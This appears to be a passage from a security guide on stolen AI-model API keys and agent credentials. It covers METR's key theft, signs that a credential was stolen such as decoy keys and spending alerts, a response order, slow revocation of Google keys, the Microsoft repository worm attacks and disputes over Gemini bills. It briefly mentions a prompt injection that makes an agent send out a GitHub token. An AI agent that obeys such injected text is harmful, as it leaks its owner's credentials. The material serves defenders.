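The stolen key belonged to METR's account for publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker accessed no sensitive information.

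METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff run very large evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so they were used to heavy usage and to odd errors about exceeding the provider's rate limits. Many of those errors were spurious.
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits.
- It wasn't paying for the credits, so no budget would run out, and at the time nobody could put a spending limit on a key of this type.

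A company that pays for its usage would at least have received a bill, but many companies whose agents work in bursts would have the same trouble telling a theft from a busy week.

The attacker's usage averaged about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. The table shows how much a daily spending cap would have saved if the attacker had used the key at that rate for 21 days before anyone noticed.

| Daily cap | Hours until the thief reaches it | Total loss | Saved |
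|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1.7 | $42,000 | $558,000 |
| $5,000 | 4.2 | $105,000 | $495,000 |
| $10,000 | 8.4 | $210,000 | $390,000 |
| $25,000 | 21 | $525,000 | $75,000 |

The real saving would probably have been larger, because a cap also interrupts the owner's work. METR's experiments on that key would have stopped within hours, and somebody would have asked why. If METR had discovered the theft on the second day, a $5,000 daily cap would have limited the thief to $10,000.

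A low cap would also have blocked METR's legitimate evaluations, some of which may cost more than the cap in a day. Separate keys would reduce this problem, because the dashboard could use a key with a low cap and the evaluations could use one with a high cap.

Once METR realized the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's machine. It revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied its disk for examination, and replaced every credential on the machine. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI company. The security firm Calif confirmed the findings and carried out its own assessment.

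METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own, and it now requires researchers to get a security review before they publish an application. It has also reduced meaningless alerts and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

### Warning signs and their weaknesses

Spending alerts can reveal that a model key has been stolen, but they often come late. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a A$10 budget on his Google Cloud account. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Google had already charged his card A$10,000 when he got the alert the next morning. Another A$15,000 followed while he was talking to Google support.

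Part of the delay comes from billing systems that take hours to add up usage. In a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a member of a family that runs a tire shop in Brazil describes a $14,000 bill. An automatic warning about suspicious activity came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear.

*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announces alerts meant to shorten the wait. They compare a project's daily AI costs with its past costs, using early estimates instead of final bills. The alerts should catch a sudden jump like the one in Davies's account. They are less likely to catch a thief who stays close to the agent's usual spending, and a theft of customer records from Salesforce may not change the model bill at all.

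A request from a new IP address or region is a strong sign of theft if the agent always works from one place. The wholesaler's agent runs on one office computer, so any use of its GitHub token from elsewhere is suspicious. The check is less useful for an agent on a cloud platform, which may change addresses several times a day. A thief can also get past a region check by renting a server in the region where the agent normally runs.

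Checking the addresses that requests came from would not have helped Davies, because the attacker never copied his key and every request reached the model from Davies's own service. Davies had published a small application months earlier and forgotten about it. The attacker found its URL and sent it more than 60,000 requests, and Google's proxy attached Davies's key to each one.

Another signal is a sign-in by an unexpected method. AI agents hosted on Microsoft's cloud have their own identities, which normally sign in with a certificate or through the platform that runs them. Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* describes a rule in its monitoring software that raises an alarm if such an identity uses a client secret instead. An intruder with administrator rights might add a client secret to an agent's identity to regain access later. Datadog advises checking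 whether the identity belongs to a known agent, and whether the sign-in's address and country match where that agent should be running.

The rule misses a thief who copies an access token after the agent has signed in, because the thief does not need to sign in. It also raises a false alarm whenever a developer has given an agent a client secret for convenience.

Thieves with valid credentials also cause errors when they try actions the credential doesn't permit or send requests faster than the provider allows. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a Google customer describes more than a billion requests on a stolen key over about a month, or nearly 400 a second. Google refused 99% for exceeding its rate limit, and the remaining 1% cost $6,909. An alert on refused requests could have exposed the theft on the first day.

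At METR, refused requests were so common that they attracted no attention. An alert can also come too late to prevent harm. It probably would have in Microsoft's five-minute case, where the agent corrected its failed requests in 28 seconds.

A decoy credential has no normal use, so any attempt to use it suggests theft. The wholesaler could create an AWS key with no permissions, save it in the office agent's settings file next to the real tokens, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Most thieves in one experiment tried planted AWS keys within 90 seconds, so the alarm could go off before a thief has done much with the real tokens. If the wholesaler puts a different decoy in each place where it keeps credentials, it can also tell which place has leaked.

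However, the lack of an alert from a decoy is weak evidence that no credentials were stolen. A prompt injection that sends out only the GitHub token won't trigger the decoy, and a thief who collects keys to sell later may not test it for months. Some thieves may recognize a decoy and leave it alone. The agent can also cause a false alarm by trying the decoy while troubleshooting a failed login.

Outsiders sometimes give the first warning. In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to advanced models. METR switched off nearly all its public services. A few days later, it restored one without noticing a bug that exposed unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had used it.

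### The order of the response

Suppose the decoy on the office computer raises an alarm on a Saturday morning. The wholesaler doesn't yet know how the thief got in or what else the thief has taken. It should do the following, in this order:

1. Revoke the exposed credentials at the services that issued them. The wholesaler disables the model key and deletes the GitHub token, even though the agent stops working.
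2. End sessions and cancel refresh tokens. The sales manager revokes the agent's grant in Salesforce, and someone logs out every session at the freight carrier. A new password alone may leave both the grant and the open sessions working.
3. Look for access that the thief has added, such as new keys, accounts or permissions at each service, and new login keys or altered agent settings on the computer.
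4. Replace every secret the agent could reach, including those that show no sign of misuse, and install the new ones only on a clean machine.
5. Review what the thief did in the agent's name. The wholesaler checks code changes, exported customer records and freight bookings, and warns customers whose data the thief copied.

Before it issues new secrets, the company has to search for any access the attacker added. If METR had only repaired the login and put a new provider key on the same machine, the attacker could have logged in with the added SSH key and stolen the new provider key too. The company should also copy the affected disks before wiping them, as METR did, because they may contain the only record of the theft.

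Help Net Security recommends finding out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, to avoid an outage. That is good advice for a leaked key that nobody seems to have used. Once a thief is using the key, waiting to revoke it will usually do more harm than an outage. A company that already keeps a list of the programs that use each key can revoke one quickly and still know what it has to repair.

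A leaked key works until it expires or someone revokes it. Deleting it from a file doesn't prevent its use, because copies remain in Git's history, in forks and with the thief.

Even revocation can take time to take effect. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials in which researchers at the security company Aikido deleted a Google API key and kept sending three to five requests a second with it. The key worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The deletion reaches Google's servers gradually, so a thief can keep trying until a request reaches a server that still accepts the key. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another.

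The delay depends on the type of credential. Aikido found that Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute and its service account keys after about five seconds. Google at first declined to fix the slower keys, but reopened the report on May 22, 2026 as a top-priority bug.

At the average rate of the METR theft, 23 extra minutes would cost about $460. The danger to data is greater, because a thief could use that time to download files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for the deletion of such a key to take effect and to watch for successful requests during that time. The console doesn't confirm when the key has stopped working. It groups rejected requests made with any deleted key under one label, so an investigator can't easily tell which key someone is still trying.

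### Microsoft's repositories, May and June 2026

Attackers hit the same Microsoft project twice, 17 days apart, and the second attack may have been possible because Microsoft hadn't replaced all its stolen secrets. On May 19, 2026, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* reports that three security firms traced the attack to secrets stolen from GitHub's build service and linked it to TeamPCP, the group behind the first LiteLLM attack.

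On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four of Microsoft's organizations within 105 seconds. StepSecurity's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* explains that someone had added malicious code to the durabletask repository through a contributor's account that attackers had compromised before. The code was part of Miasma, a self-spreading program that steals credentials, and could run when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. According to the reports, the stolen secrets belonged to Microsoft's build system and its contributors, not to AI agents.

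TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* states in its summary that the attacker reused secrets that Microsoft had never replaced. The researchers were less certain. OpenSourceMalware wrote only that whoever held the credentials in May "plausibly never fully lost them". StepSecurity, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered three explanations:

- Microsoft had not completely replaced the account's credentials after May 19.
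- The contributor had opened an infected project, and the worm had stolen new tokens.
- The attacker had used a different contributor's token.

Unreplaced secrets are a plausible explanation for how the attacker got in, but not an established one. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content, and that it had notified a small number of customers, but it did not mention how the attacker got in. It later told Expert Insights, for *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), that it had restored all the repositories after a review.

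If the worm stole new tokens from the contributor, then besides replacing the old tokens, the contributor would have needed to remove every infected project before using the new ones.

It is also unclear how many of the 73 disabled repositories were compromised. Several reports describe all 73 as compromised, but StepSecurity's account begins with malicious code in one of them. OpenSourceMalware thinks that GitHub's automated system disabled repositories by organization and ownership, which could have included clean ones. The shutdown disrupted other companies whose build systems fetched a program from one of the disabled repositories each time they published an application to Azure.

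GitHub responded faster to its own breach. According to the security company Sophos, GitHub detected the intrusion on May 19, the day of the first durabletask attack, and replaced its critical secrets that same day.

### Who pays for a stolen key

Three developers in Mexico normally paid Google about $180 a month for AI services. On February 11 and 12, 2026, someone used their API key to generate text and images with Gemini 3 Pro, running up a bill of $82,314.44, more than 450 times their usual monthly bill. The reports don't indicate that an agent used the key.

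Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that a Google representative referred the developers to the company's Shared Responsibility Model, under which Google protects its infrastructure and customers protect their credentials. The developers replied that they had made no obvious mistake and that such a jump in their bill was clearly abuse. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* adds that they wanted Google to freeze a service until someone had reviewed its unusual usage, and to offer a spending cap for each service.

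Google's argument is weaker when customers exposed their keys by following Google's own instructions. For years, Google told customers to put keys for its Maps service in the public code of their websites, where the keys only identified the customer's project. If someone later turned on Gemini in that project, the same keys also worked for Gemini. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 active keys on the public internet that worked with Gemini. Google said it had begun to detect leaked keys and block them from Gemini.

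It is unclear whether the Mexican developers' key leaked this way. Some people claimed the developers had published it on GitHub, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it.

Rod Danan, who runs a company for job applicants, blamed the Maps instructions. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that his bill had never exceeded $50 a month until March 2026, when Google charged him $10,138 within minutes, almost entirely for video and images he had not requested. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund. It reimbursed him and another customer after The Register published their stories. Google told The Register that most such thefts begin with customers who accidentally publish their credentials.

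In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another customer blames a Maps key created in 2018.

| Customer | Unauthorized charges | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers in Mexico | $82,314 | Unresolved when the news reports appeared |
| Jesse Davies | A$25,673 | Apparently waived; the bank returned the payments |
| Rod Danan | $10,138 | Refunded after press coverage |
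| Owner of the 2018 Maps key | About $19,000 | Still disputed after 60 days |

The table includes only customers who made their cases public, so it can't show how often Google forgives a bill, but it does show that the outcome is hard to predict. Google has made firmer promises about other kinds of theft. *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million* (Weiss, 2023) reported an offer to cover the costs of attacks that used customers' accounts to mine cryptocurrency.

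There are good reasons for the customer and the provider to share the cost. Only the customer can keep a key out of a public file. But the provider sees the usage first and can stop it, while the customer may wait hours for the usage figures.

### New spending limits

At the time of the Mexican theft, developers could limit the number of requests or ask for budget alerts, according to Tom's Hardware. On March 16, 2026, Google introduced a monthly spending cap for each project that uses the Gemini API. The cap takes effect with a delay of about ten minutes, and customers must pay for usage during that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

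If the Mexican developers had been able to set a $300 cap, the thief would have reached it in less than 11 minutes at the average rate of $1,715 an hour, and would have spent another $286 during the delay. The developers would have owed about $586 instead of $82,314, or somewhat more if the thief spent faster at the start.

Google also sets its own spending limit for each account, which customers may mistake for a cap they control. This limit rises automatically as the account spends more, so a thief's spending can help raise it. Davies's account had a $2,000 limit until the attack pushed his spending past $1,000, when Google moved him to a tier with a limit of at least $20,000. Johnson reports that a $250 limit can rise to $100,000 once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. Google said it would keep these automatic increases.

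In November, Google made spending caps generally available across its wider cloud platform, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). The caps cover four services, including Gemini. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap applies to one service in one project, and that customers who buy through a reseller can't use caps. A cap stops new requests but lets running ones finish, and the customer still pays for those.

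These caps also apply only to monthly spending. An organization with large and irregular costs, like METR, might need a monthly cap of $300,000, which a thief spending $28,600 a day would take more than ten days to reach. If a customer lifts a cap to restore service before finding the stolen key, no cap will limit the thief's spending for the rest of the month unless the customer sets a higher one.
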